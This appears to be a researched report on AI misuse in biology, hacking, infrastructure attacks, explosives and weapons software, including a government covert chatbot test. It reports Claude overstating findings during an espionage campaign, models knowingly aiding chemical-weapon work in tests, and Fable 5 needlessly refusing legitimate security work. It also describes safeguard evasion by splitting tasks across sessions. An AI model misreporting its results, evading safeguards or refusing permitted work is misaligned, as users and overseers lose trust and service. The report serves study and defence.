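OpenAI relies more on a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which it offers only to approved customers. Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute were among the first organisations to work with the model. At first, only qualified customers in the United States could use it (Tarre, *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). By June, eligible organisations anywhere could apply (Tarre, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026).

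OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that buying a subscription does not give access to the model. Organisations must apply, and the application page, OpenAI's *Request access*, lists legitimate scientific research among the conditions. The model can help plan experiments and work out why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI expects novices to struggle with that kind of problem, so it has a strong reason to control who uses the model.

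Organisations that don't need the specialist model can apply for easier access to the ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks them to describe the organisation and what it plans to do. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as biosafety and security controls, and it acknowledges that the standard safeguards can seriously hinder beneficial research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also offers access to vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

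These programmes would not have prevented any of Anthropic's five cases. All five involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which anyone in a supported country can use, and none involved Fable or Mythos. Anthropic's argument is about stronger models, where it is more convincing. If Opus 5 can draft a grant application in an hour, a better model without its biology classifier could presumably do more. But to stop work like that in the toxin cases, the company would also have to require verification for much of what Opus already does in biology, and far more scientists would have to apply.

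Anthropic says it needs to retain data to detect misuse, but many businesses refuse to let an outside company keep their conversations. When it launched Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in cloud storage that the customer controls. Automated checks can still look for misuse, but by default the customer does any human review. This could work well for a drug company with one suspicious employee, but it would be of little use if the customer itself were the problem, as with the platform behind the chikungunya request. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

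Vetting would also have to look at more than credentials. The bird flu researcher appeared to be affiliated with a credible institution, and both toxin researchers worked within state programmes. All three might have passed a check of employment and funding, so their country would have been the most likely reason to reject them. Weber told Volz that the United States must deny these models to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea because those countries continue to develop banned biological weapons. If the anonymous expert is right, such a policy would mostly shut out ordinary scientists, and some of them would go on paying resellers for access.

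## AI-run hacking campaigns and the limits placed on hacking help

In the biology cases, Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists meant harm. Intent is much clearer in its hacking cases, because the users broke into other people's computers and some then demanded money. It is harder to establish how much of the work AI did and whether attacks like these could kill people.

### The campaign of September 2025

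In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its tool for programmers, against organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed that it got into a handful of them. The hackers were collecting intelligence, and Anthropic reports no attempt at sabotage, even at the chemical manufacturers.

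The hackers chose each target and then let Claude do most of the hands-on work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. Anthropic puts Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90%. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage. At its busiest, Claude handled several requests per second, faster than any human operator could have.

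If people did only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Anthropic's Jacob Klein gave a similar estimate in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. But Anthropic based its percentage on the number and timing of requests, which are a poor measure of each task's difficulty or importance. People built the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part.

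Claude also made mistakes that slowed the hackers. It often overstated what it had found, reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. People therefore had to check its results, and CyberScoop counted at least four points in the operation where they did so. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the campaign. Anthropic noticed it because the activity went on for so long, and by then the hackers had broken into some of their targets. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. It then improved its hacking classifiers and began developing ways to detect such campaigns earlier.

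### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers thought Anthropic had published too little to support its account. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, objected that the account contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations can look for in their own networks. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same objection, since good incident reports usually include them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

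Beaumont also thought the attackers could have done the same things with existing tools. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had accelerated. Her criticism is the more important one because it is about uplift. Sharing indicators privately does not answer it, because a list of the attackers' servers can confirm that an attack took place but can't show how long it would have taken without Claude.

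Others questioned Anthropic's motives. In heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the researcher Daniel Card calls the announcement "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accused the company of using dubious studies to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Anthropic does benefit if people believe its models are powerful, but it also disclosed that Claude had invented results and that its safeguards had failed to keep the attackers out, which would be unusual in an advertisement.

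Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, wondered why Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose owner could watch them, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the job. The scientists in the biology cases also went to a lot of trouble to reach Claude. Klein based the attribution to China mainly on the targets and on similarities to earlier state-sponsored groups. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

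Some news reports overstated or understated the attack's success. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was the number of targets. Heise online wrote that the attack was ultimately prevented, although some of the intrusions had succeeded.

### Spies and extortionists in 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported that every type of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals, was now working in a similar way. In most of the new hacking cases it investigated, AI carried out or coordinated the operation instead of just answering questions.

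One was a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. Its operators were especially interested in military drones and copied entire mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. AI helped at every stage and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, but people decided whom to attack.

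Anthropic was most concerned about how quickly this group could recover after defenders noticed it. In the past, once security companies learned to recognise a group's software, the group had to spend time and money replacing it. With AI doing much of that work, the attackers may be able to replace their software faster than defenders can learn to recognise the new version. Anthropic says this is true "at least in theory" and does not report how often the group managed it.

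The other case involved ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several sets of users it suspects are affiliates. They began stealing data in bulk from one software company within hours of first gaining access. At another victim, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. They also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. One suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

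The affiliates also stole their victims' credentials for AI services. They used one stolen credential for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the activity appeared to come from the legitimate customer. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts it had linked to the group and contacted victims and authorities. It does not say what first alerted it to either the Russian operation or the affiliates.

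These cases are better evidence that AI speeds up hacking than that it gives attackers new skills. Anthropic says the attackers relied on familiar methods and that AI mainly reduced the labour. It also warns against judging harm by how autonomously the AI acted, because people directed every step of several of the most serious intrusions. A lightly supervised operation might also do little damage.

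Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. It says their safeguards greatly reduce how much they can help with harmful tasks, but its report only covers the period up to August, when Fable 5 had been available to the public for about two months. The attackers ran all of these campaigns with weaker models.

### A software flaw that its developers had not found

Anthropic can observe only what people do with Claude, but Google's security researchers found evidence of AI use by examining an attacker's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were planning to attack many organisations through a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's developers. The flaw was in a popular administration tool and weakened the login process, though an attacker would still have needed a valid password.

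Google alerted the developers, who have since issued a patch. It thinks its discovery may have prevented the campaign. The attack might have failed anyway, because the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

The code included textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of text written by a language model. Google has high confidence that the criminals used AI to find the flaw and to exploit it, but does not believe they used its own model, Gemini. The style of the code is good evidence that AI helped write it, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google notes that the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, which ordinary scanning tools tend to miss and language models are good at spotting, but a person could still have found it and asked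 a model to write the code.

More direct evidence comes from a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude, two of whose members were undergraduates. Their automated research produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (previously unknown flaws) in one month, and Anthropic reports that the group used its own laboratory to confirm several such flaws. A flaw in widely used software gives an attacker a way into many organisations at once, so a steady supply of them could matter more than any single intrusion.

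### How a cyberattack could kill

Almost everything in these cases was theft, and stealing something like an airline's passenger records does not kill anyone. A cyberattack endangers lives when it stops or alters something people depend on, such as clean water, and staff cannot restore it or work around it in time.

Hospitals are especially exposed because an attacker does not need to understand any medical equipment. In 2024 criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, to attack Synnovis, a company that provides blood tests for hospitals in Britain. Hospitals and other medical facilities postponed more than 10,000 appointments and cancelled more than 1,700 planned procedures. Claims Journal (2025) reports that one patient died after a long wait for a blood test result, and that the hospital trust's investigation found the delay had contributed to the death.

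Nothing in that account suggests that the criminals used AI, so the case gives a baseline for what such attacks can do without it. It also shows how AI could contribute to deaths without anyone planning to kill. If AI lets extortion gangs attack more organisations with the same staff, and they do not avoid hospitals, more patients will wait too long for treatment. Any resulting deaths would be hard to count, because news of the Synnovis finding came about a year after the attack, and investigators might not know whether the attackers had used a chatbot.

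The American Hospital Association (2026) forecasts more AI-assisted malware and searches for software flaws this year. The Chinese-speaking group looking for zero-days had roughly fifty targets, including healthcare and energy organisations. The successful intrusions that Anthropic describes were at an education company, a retailer and a government agency.

### Water, power and refrigeration

The best-documented AI-assisted attack on infrastructure took place at a water and drainage utility in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models against several Mexican government organisations. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered material from the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to examine the part involving the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts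 written by AI.

The attacker got into the utility's office network in January. While surveying that network, Claude identified a system connected to the industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in such equipment and little knowledge of it. Claude then tried to get into that system and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls.

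Dragos concluded that AI made the attacker faster but gave them no new ability to interfere with industrial equipment. It also said that some public discussion of autonomous attacks on infrastructure has been hype, even though it sells protection against them. Still, this attacker seems to have come for data and then tried to reach a water system's controls because a model identified them. Anyone who breaks into a utility's office network for ordinary criminal reasons could now be led to its controls in the same way.

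In August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* warned of hackers using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps and other machinery. The five US agencies did not name the hackers and judged that the activity was probably reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also distinguishes the activity from confirmed destructive attacks.

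Other attacks that summer did have physical effects. Dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions, allegedly by Iranian hackers, according to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, cites a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant. The shutdown did not affect the wider electricity supply.

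No public evidence shows that AI caused the pressure changes or the shutdown at the power plant, although Sabin notes that the AI-generated scripts and the attacks on water systems involved the same kind of device. Other attacks disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October and spread across Europe in November. Researchers at the security firm Recorded Future believe that an Iranian group or one of its affiliates was probably responsible and that the group is building AI into its operations. They have not determined whether AI played a part in the refrigeration attacks, according to Sabin (2026) in *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption*.

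AI could certainly have helped. Claroty, another industrial security company, told Sabin that it had used AI to reproduce six months of manual research on the refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6, though it already knew what a correct answer looked like. Its field technology chief, Sean Tufts, thinks geopolitics explains more of the increase in industrial hacking than AI does. Iran and the United States are at war, and he says the hackers have "taken the gloves off".

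| Attack | Evidence that the attackers used AI | Known physical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, early 2026 | Strong, from recovered files | None |
| US industrial controllers, August 2026 | Stated by five US agencies | None confirmed |
| US water utilities, summer 2026 | Not established | Pressure changes and boil-water notices |
| British power plant, summer 2026 | Not established | Four-day shutdown |
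| European refrigeration, autumn 2026 | Not determined | Disruption at hundreds of supermarkets |
| British blood-test provider, 2024 | None reported | Contributed to one death |

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly attributed a death to an AI-assisted attack on power, water or hospital systems. Some attacks have caused physical damage, but there is no good evidence that AI was used in any of them. This may be partly because victims rarely see how an attacker prepared. Researchers could document AI's role in Mexico only because they had recovered the attacker's files.

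Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the reconnaissance the agencies described was the first half of an attack, and that the second half would take little effort. He may be too pessimistic about attacks meant to kill, because stopping a controller is much easier than causing a lasting danger that operators fail to notice or correct, and the Mexican attacker didn't even manage to stop one. But Proctor is right that utilities should plan for losing control of their equipment, whether or not AI helps the attacker.

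### What Claude Fable 5 blocks

Security work is harder to filter than weapons biology because so many people do it every day. Anthropic trained Fable 5's hacking classifiers to sort requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It published the categories after it restored public access to the model in the summer of 2026.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
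|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware; sabotage of power, water or medical devices | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them; security assessments of industrial control systems | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing code, installing updates, investigating an attack | Allow |

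Fable 5's enlarged safety margin covers much of the low-risk category and some benign work, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

A water utility should be able to get Fable 5's help with most of what the five US agencies recommended in August, such as installing patches and disconnecting controllers from the internet, because that work falls under benign use. But if the utility hired a consultant to test whether a hacker could reach its pumps, the classifier would block the consultant's requests. Anthropic accepts that professionals do this work every day, but the text of a request may not show whether the system's owner has given permission.

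Anthropic wants defenders to be able to check their own software for flaws, but it tries to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. This boundary will move as other models improve, so Anthropic could allow a search next year that it blocks this year, even if Fable 5 has not changed.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic has also drafted a scale for describing how serious a hacking jailbreak is, so that companies and governments can discuss one in the same terms. The scale runs from 0, which is purely informational, to 4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the results:

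- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks or targets does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find out about it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak gets a 0 regardless of how it scores on the others. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell just before then would have been dangerous, but today it would get a 0 because every scanner can already detect the flaw.

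Attackers need a universal jailbreak less in hacking than in biology, because one answer can be enough if it reveals an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Adding up the scores could understate the danger of a jailbreak that works only on such a narrow task, so reviewers are allowed to raise the final grade but not lower it.

That rule limits leniency only at the last step. The four scores also depend on judgement, and a company that grades jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score them low. The scale would be more useful if outside testers independently scored the same jailbreaks and reached similar grades. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. It worked on it with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that began with a model Anthropic considered too risky to release.

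### Restricted models and verified defenders

That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic delayed its wider release in April 2026 because it feared that malicious users would exploit the model, according to a Fortune newsletter quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first.

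This approach depends on defenders having a useful head start. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in its ability to exploit flaws. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws in practice. If the estimate is right, defenders had about seven months before they could expect ordinary progress to produce similar models elsewhere. A large software company can fix a lot in that time, but a utility that cannot easily shut down its equipment may not even have installed the patches.

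Criminals also try to steal access to restricted models. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that every attempt to reach the model failed. Contractors did obtain a key to Mythos Preview that spring.

OpenAI's trusted access for security work restricts users instead of withholding the whole model. In OpenAI's tests, the settings for verified defenders restored nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's ability to exploit software flaws, which its normal safeguards block. The ShinyHunters affiliates were already using AI credentials stolen from legitimate customers, and an account stolen from a verified defender would be much more useful to them. OpenAI could tell the thief from the defender only by watching what the account does.

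### The complaint from defenders

Users in general complained about Fable 5's needless refusals, but the refusals are a bigger problem for security professionals, because a classifier that blocks attacks also blocks much of their work. Criminals can switch to a model with weaker safeguards or steal an account, while a consultant with a contract and a reputation to protect may have to accept the refusal.

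Anthropic does not dispute that it blocks legitimate work. It describes blocking high-risk requests as a temporary measure until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy, and says it can adjust the safety margin in the meantime. When it disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign, it defended continuing to release models that hackers could misuse in this way, on the grounds that the same abilities are crucial for defence. Its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence. OpenAI responds to complaints about blocked work by restoring most of its model's abilities to professionals who verify their identity.

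Verification is reasonable for a security company that can spend a few days on an application, but it may help less for small water utilities like those attacked in the summer of 2026. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise that their controllers are exposed to the internet. Such a utility is unlikely to apply for special access to an AI model, so any benefit would have to reach it through the contractors who maintain its equipment.

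## Explosives, chemical weapons and missiles: the public cases

Police and prosecutors, not AI companies, have provided most of the public evidence about chatbots and explosives. They usually found it only after someone had built a device.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old US Army Green Beret, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, just before the truck exploded. Seven people had minor injuries, according to The News International. Six days later police announced that he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. Fortune (2025) reported that he asked about explosives, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The day before he rented the truck, he asked about getting and using explosives, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in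 the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025).

The Las Vegas sheriff, Kevin McMahill, called generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. In a statement carried by WebJosh's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas*, OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given information that was already public. Both accounts can be true. Any search engine can answer a question about fireworks law, so a chatbot's answer adds almost nothing. But Information Age reports that Livelsberger allegedly also used ChatGPT to work out how much explosive he needed. Applying facts to one person's plan is closer to real help, even if all the facts are public. Livelsberger, a special forces soldier, may have needed that help less than most people would.

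Police learned of the chats by going through his searches after his death, and they were still examining his laptop, phone and watch nearly a week later. Several of the questions would have looked ordinary on their own, and a filter that blocked everyone who asked about fireworks law would be useless.

The case is weaker evidence about mass-casualty attacks than its fame suggests. Authorities said Livelsberger did not intend to kill anyone else, but Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* lists the explosion among "mass casualty events" that chatbots have facilitated. Experts who spoke to the Las Vegas Review-Journal disagreed about how worrying ChatGPT's role was, though many thought policy lagged behind the technology.

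### What later prosecutions have established

In May 2025 a car bomb destroyed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing the bomber, Guy Edward Bartkus, and injuring many others. A month later prosecutors charged a man from Washington state with material support for terrorism, alleging that he had shipped Bartkus large quantities of explosive material. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* cites records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus researched how to make powerful explosions in January, almost four months before the attack. The department does not name the application or describe its responses.

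Those records come from an affidavit, which gives only the investigators' side, and Bartkus cannot be tried. They suggest that a company or the police had months to notice him. However, the alleged crime was supplying the materials, which a chatbot could not have done. Prosecutors say Bartkus got them from a person who shared his views.

Michael Gann pleaded guilty in New York to making explosives, which he stored on Manhattan rooftops. He set one off near the East River, then threw others from a bridge to try to get rid of them. One landed on subway tracks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Charged For Making And Attempting To Use Improvised Explosive* alleges at least seven devices, while CBS News' *Man convicted of making explosives, throwing one onto NYC subway tracks* reports six. Gann told police that he was trying to make pyrotechnics, had learned how on the internet,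 and had used AI to find out which chemicals to combine.

His guilty plea establishes that he made explosives, but not how much AI helped him. In CBS News' account, the only evidence that AI helped is what he told police, and he had also searched the web. A police official said that even a small device of this kind could be deadly close to a subway car, so bad advice about explosives can be dangerous even when the person who receives it does not want to kill anyone.

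In November 2026 a court heard that AI had encouraged a "doomsday prepper" who made an explosive device, according to Talker News' *Is ChatGPT to blame for doomsday dude building a bomb?* (2026). The police raid on his apartment led to the evacuation of 80 properties. The claim about AI was a statement in court, not a finding, and any defendant stands to gain if part of the blame is placed on a chatbot.

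In *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI in some way. Not all of them involved a bomb. In one of the best-known recent attacks by a chatbot user, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed three classmates in May 2025 after spending months refining a manifesto and a plan with a chatbot, according to Security Management.

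### How good is the help?

Tests by campaign groups suggest that it is fairly easy to get some sort of answer. Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog, sent 27 models more than 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. ICCT describes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers. That version is much more reassuring because it implies that the other two-thirds were safe, which a 32% failure rate across requests does not show.

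The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and CNN tested ten popular chatbots by posing as people interested in violence. Eight helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses. But these figures cover shootings and stabbings as well as bombings, and CCDH counted a map of a school as help. US government testers have also obtained bomb plans from chatbots. Building a working bomb takes more than a usable answer, and none of the campaign groups' testers built anything.

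There is clearer evidence from Nigeria of what happens when people act on a chatbot's answers. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, interviewed Boko Haram militants, who described using chatbots to make their explosive devices more powerful. According to The Decoder's account of the study, one faction also used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its fighters could jump over trenches. Eighteen died in training, and eight made the jump. This doesn't show whether the advice on explosives was any good, but it does show that a group can be enthusiastic about AI and still get poor results from it. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but Juelich describes its use of AI so far as conventional.

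### A weapons team in northern Yemen

The users whom Anthropic found in northern Yemen were much more capable. They were running three programmes, for a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glide version. They used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software, which steers a flying vehicle and keeps it stable. They ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

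Claude's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole aim. The team then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the team asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong.

Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon, but it acknowledges that it could see only part of the programme. In all four of Anthropic's weapons-software cases, the users already had expertise and access to hardware. In Yemen, Claude mainly replaced labour, as it had for the hackers. A small team short of engineers may gain more from this than an established arms manufacturer would. A failed test does not show that Claude's code was poor, since a rocket can fail for many reasons unrelated to software. Anthropic's models have improved steadily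 at weapons development in the company's own simulated tests.

Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the team and passed information to public and private partners. By then the team had built an offline simulation toolkit that works without Claude, so it could still use the toolkit after the ban. Another banned user, a Chinese defence researcher, wrote software for suppressing air defences and connected that software to a model on an internal network, where Anthropic could not have switched it off.

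Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) calls the users fighters and mentions the offensive by the Iran-backed Houthi rebels. Anthropic describes the users as a cell based in northern Yemen. Any Houthi connection is a guess, though an obvious one given the location.

### Why screening one conversation is not enough

Code that keeps an aircraft level is as useful in a crop-survey drone as in a weapon, and a classifier that reads only one conversation about that code may have no way to tell which it is for. In another of Anthropic's investigations, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying software. The safeguards worked less well when the user split the project into small tasks spread over later sessions.

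Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds of an account belonging to a weapons team are 1 to a million, and that each session is twice as likely to come from such a team as from a civilian engineer. One session raises the odds to 2 to a million, which would justify nothing. But if each session is independent evidence, the odds keep doubling:

odds after n sessions = starting odds × 2ⁿ

After 20 sessions the odds are about even. If the team spreads those sessions equally over four accounts, and nobody connects the accounts, the odds for each account reach only about 1 to 31,000.

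Real sessions are not independent, so the true gain is smaller. A university rocket club, for example, would look slightly suspicious in every session for the same innocent reason, so twenty sessions would not make it twenty times as suspicious as one.

Account-level review may help more by turning up one revealing document. In a Russian case, an employee of a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The requests for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches looked mundane. But the employee also had Claude write briefings for the bureau's director that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Anyone who had read one of those briefings would have reason to suspect the requests for price quotes.

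Account-level review also has limits. A group of Russian freelancers building software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary work, so a reviewer who opened one of those eight would have found no sign of the drone work. The method needs stored conversations, which zero data retention rules out. It also takes time, and the Yemen team still had access to Claude on the day of its test firing.

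Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have traditionally discovered such weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company can sometimes detect one while the engineers are still writing the code. This gives defenders an advantage if the company reviews the account before the weapon works.

Anthropic says it has used its findings to improve its safeguards, and it recently launched classifiers designed to detect and block work on high-yield explosives and weapons development. Its September report gives no figures for how much of this work they catch or how many harmless conversations they block. Miners and demolition firms use explosives legally, and civilian engineers write much of the same control software as missile engineers, so false positives are likely here too. The new classifiers should make it harder to get help with openly stated weapons work,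 but they will do less against a team that splits the work across sessions, unless Anthropic also uses them to connect those sessions.

### Chemical weapons: a thin public record

The public knows much less about attempts to misuse AI for chemical weapons. Anthropic's September report covers seven kinds of harm, but not chemical weapons. Its closest cases involve the two toxin researchers, whom it counts under biology. The company says it chose its most notable and novel cases, so the omission does not mean that nobody tried. Some of the hundreds of ChatGPT users who reportedly asked about biological weapons and poisons may have wanted a chemical agent, but no published breakdown separates them. None of the prosecutions described above involved a poison or a chemical agent.

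Concern about the misuse of AI for chemical weapons predates today's chatbots. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-design model had generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical warfare agents. The researchers did not make any of the molecules.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's own work. According to the report, Opus 4.6 and its predecessor were more open to harmful misuse in tests where they operated a computer through its ordinary screen interface. They had sometimes ended up "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development", wording that attracted attention and is quoted in SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

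The headline omits the important qualifier "in small ways". The finding concerns the model's willingness to help and doesn't measure whether that help would have brought anyone closer to a weapon. It is still a bad sign, because a model that refuses in a chat window may be less careful when it is operating someone's computer, and people increasingly use models that way. SOFX also reports that Anthropic rated the chance of catastrophe as "very low but not negligible", but that rating was about sabotage by the model, so it should not reassure anyone about chemical misuse by people.

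The best public evidence of models' ability to help is still the small chemistry trial of Claude Mythos 5, in which the model gave moderate help. The 2025 public jailbreak challenge also used questions about chemical weapons, but it tested Anthropic's classifiers, not whether the answers would work.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty that bans these weapons, treats AI as both a risk and a possible aid to its work. It held a global conference on the subject in Morocco in October 2024. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants but have no access to chatbot logs, so they would learn of a suspicious conversation only if a company or a government told them.

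## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

Investigators at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for the US Congress, got bomb plans from chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO how people could use commercial AI to threaten national security and damage the economy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, gives the results of four tests that its investigators ran in the spring without telling the companies.

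The investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI platforms as of April. GAO had chosen two scenarios with advice from experts: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators bypassed them every time with common techniques, and each platform produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO had already said in December 2025 that no generative AI system was immune to misuse, so the failures can't have surprised it. The new finding was that the investigators could obtain whole plans, which GAO then tried to check.

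Some coverage made the results sound broader than they were. GAO tested only two of the four chatbots on a bombing, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) opens by linking the leading platforms as a group to homemade bombs and mass-casualty attacks.

### How GAO checked the plans

Lichtenberg's *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (2026) reports that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". Its investigators first worked out with experts which parts of the plans they could safely check. They then did research, conducted surveillance and interviewed specialists, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT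 and cybersecurity audits, said the experts had confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an impact.

An expert can read instructions and judge whether they would work for a competent person, but will find it much harder to tell how often a beginner would get them wrong. GAO did not test every step. In the 2025 laboratory trial with novices, the models also gave usable instructions for routine procedures, but very few participants completed the core tasks.

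GAO did find mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform drew a map with roads in the wrong places, and that a site visit in another test revealed an obstacle that would have made the attack harder. An attacker could correct errors like these by visiting the site. A mistake in bomb instructions is harder to notice, and could make the device fail or kill the person building it.

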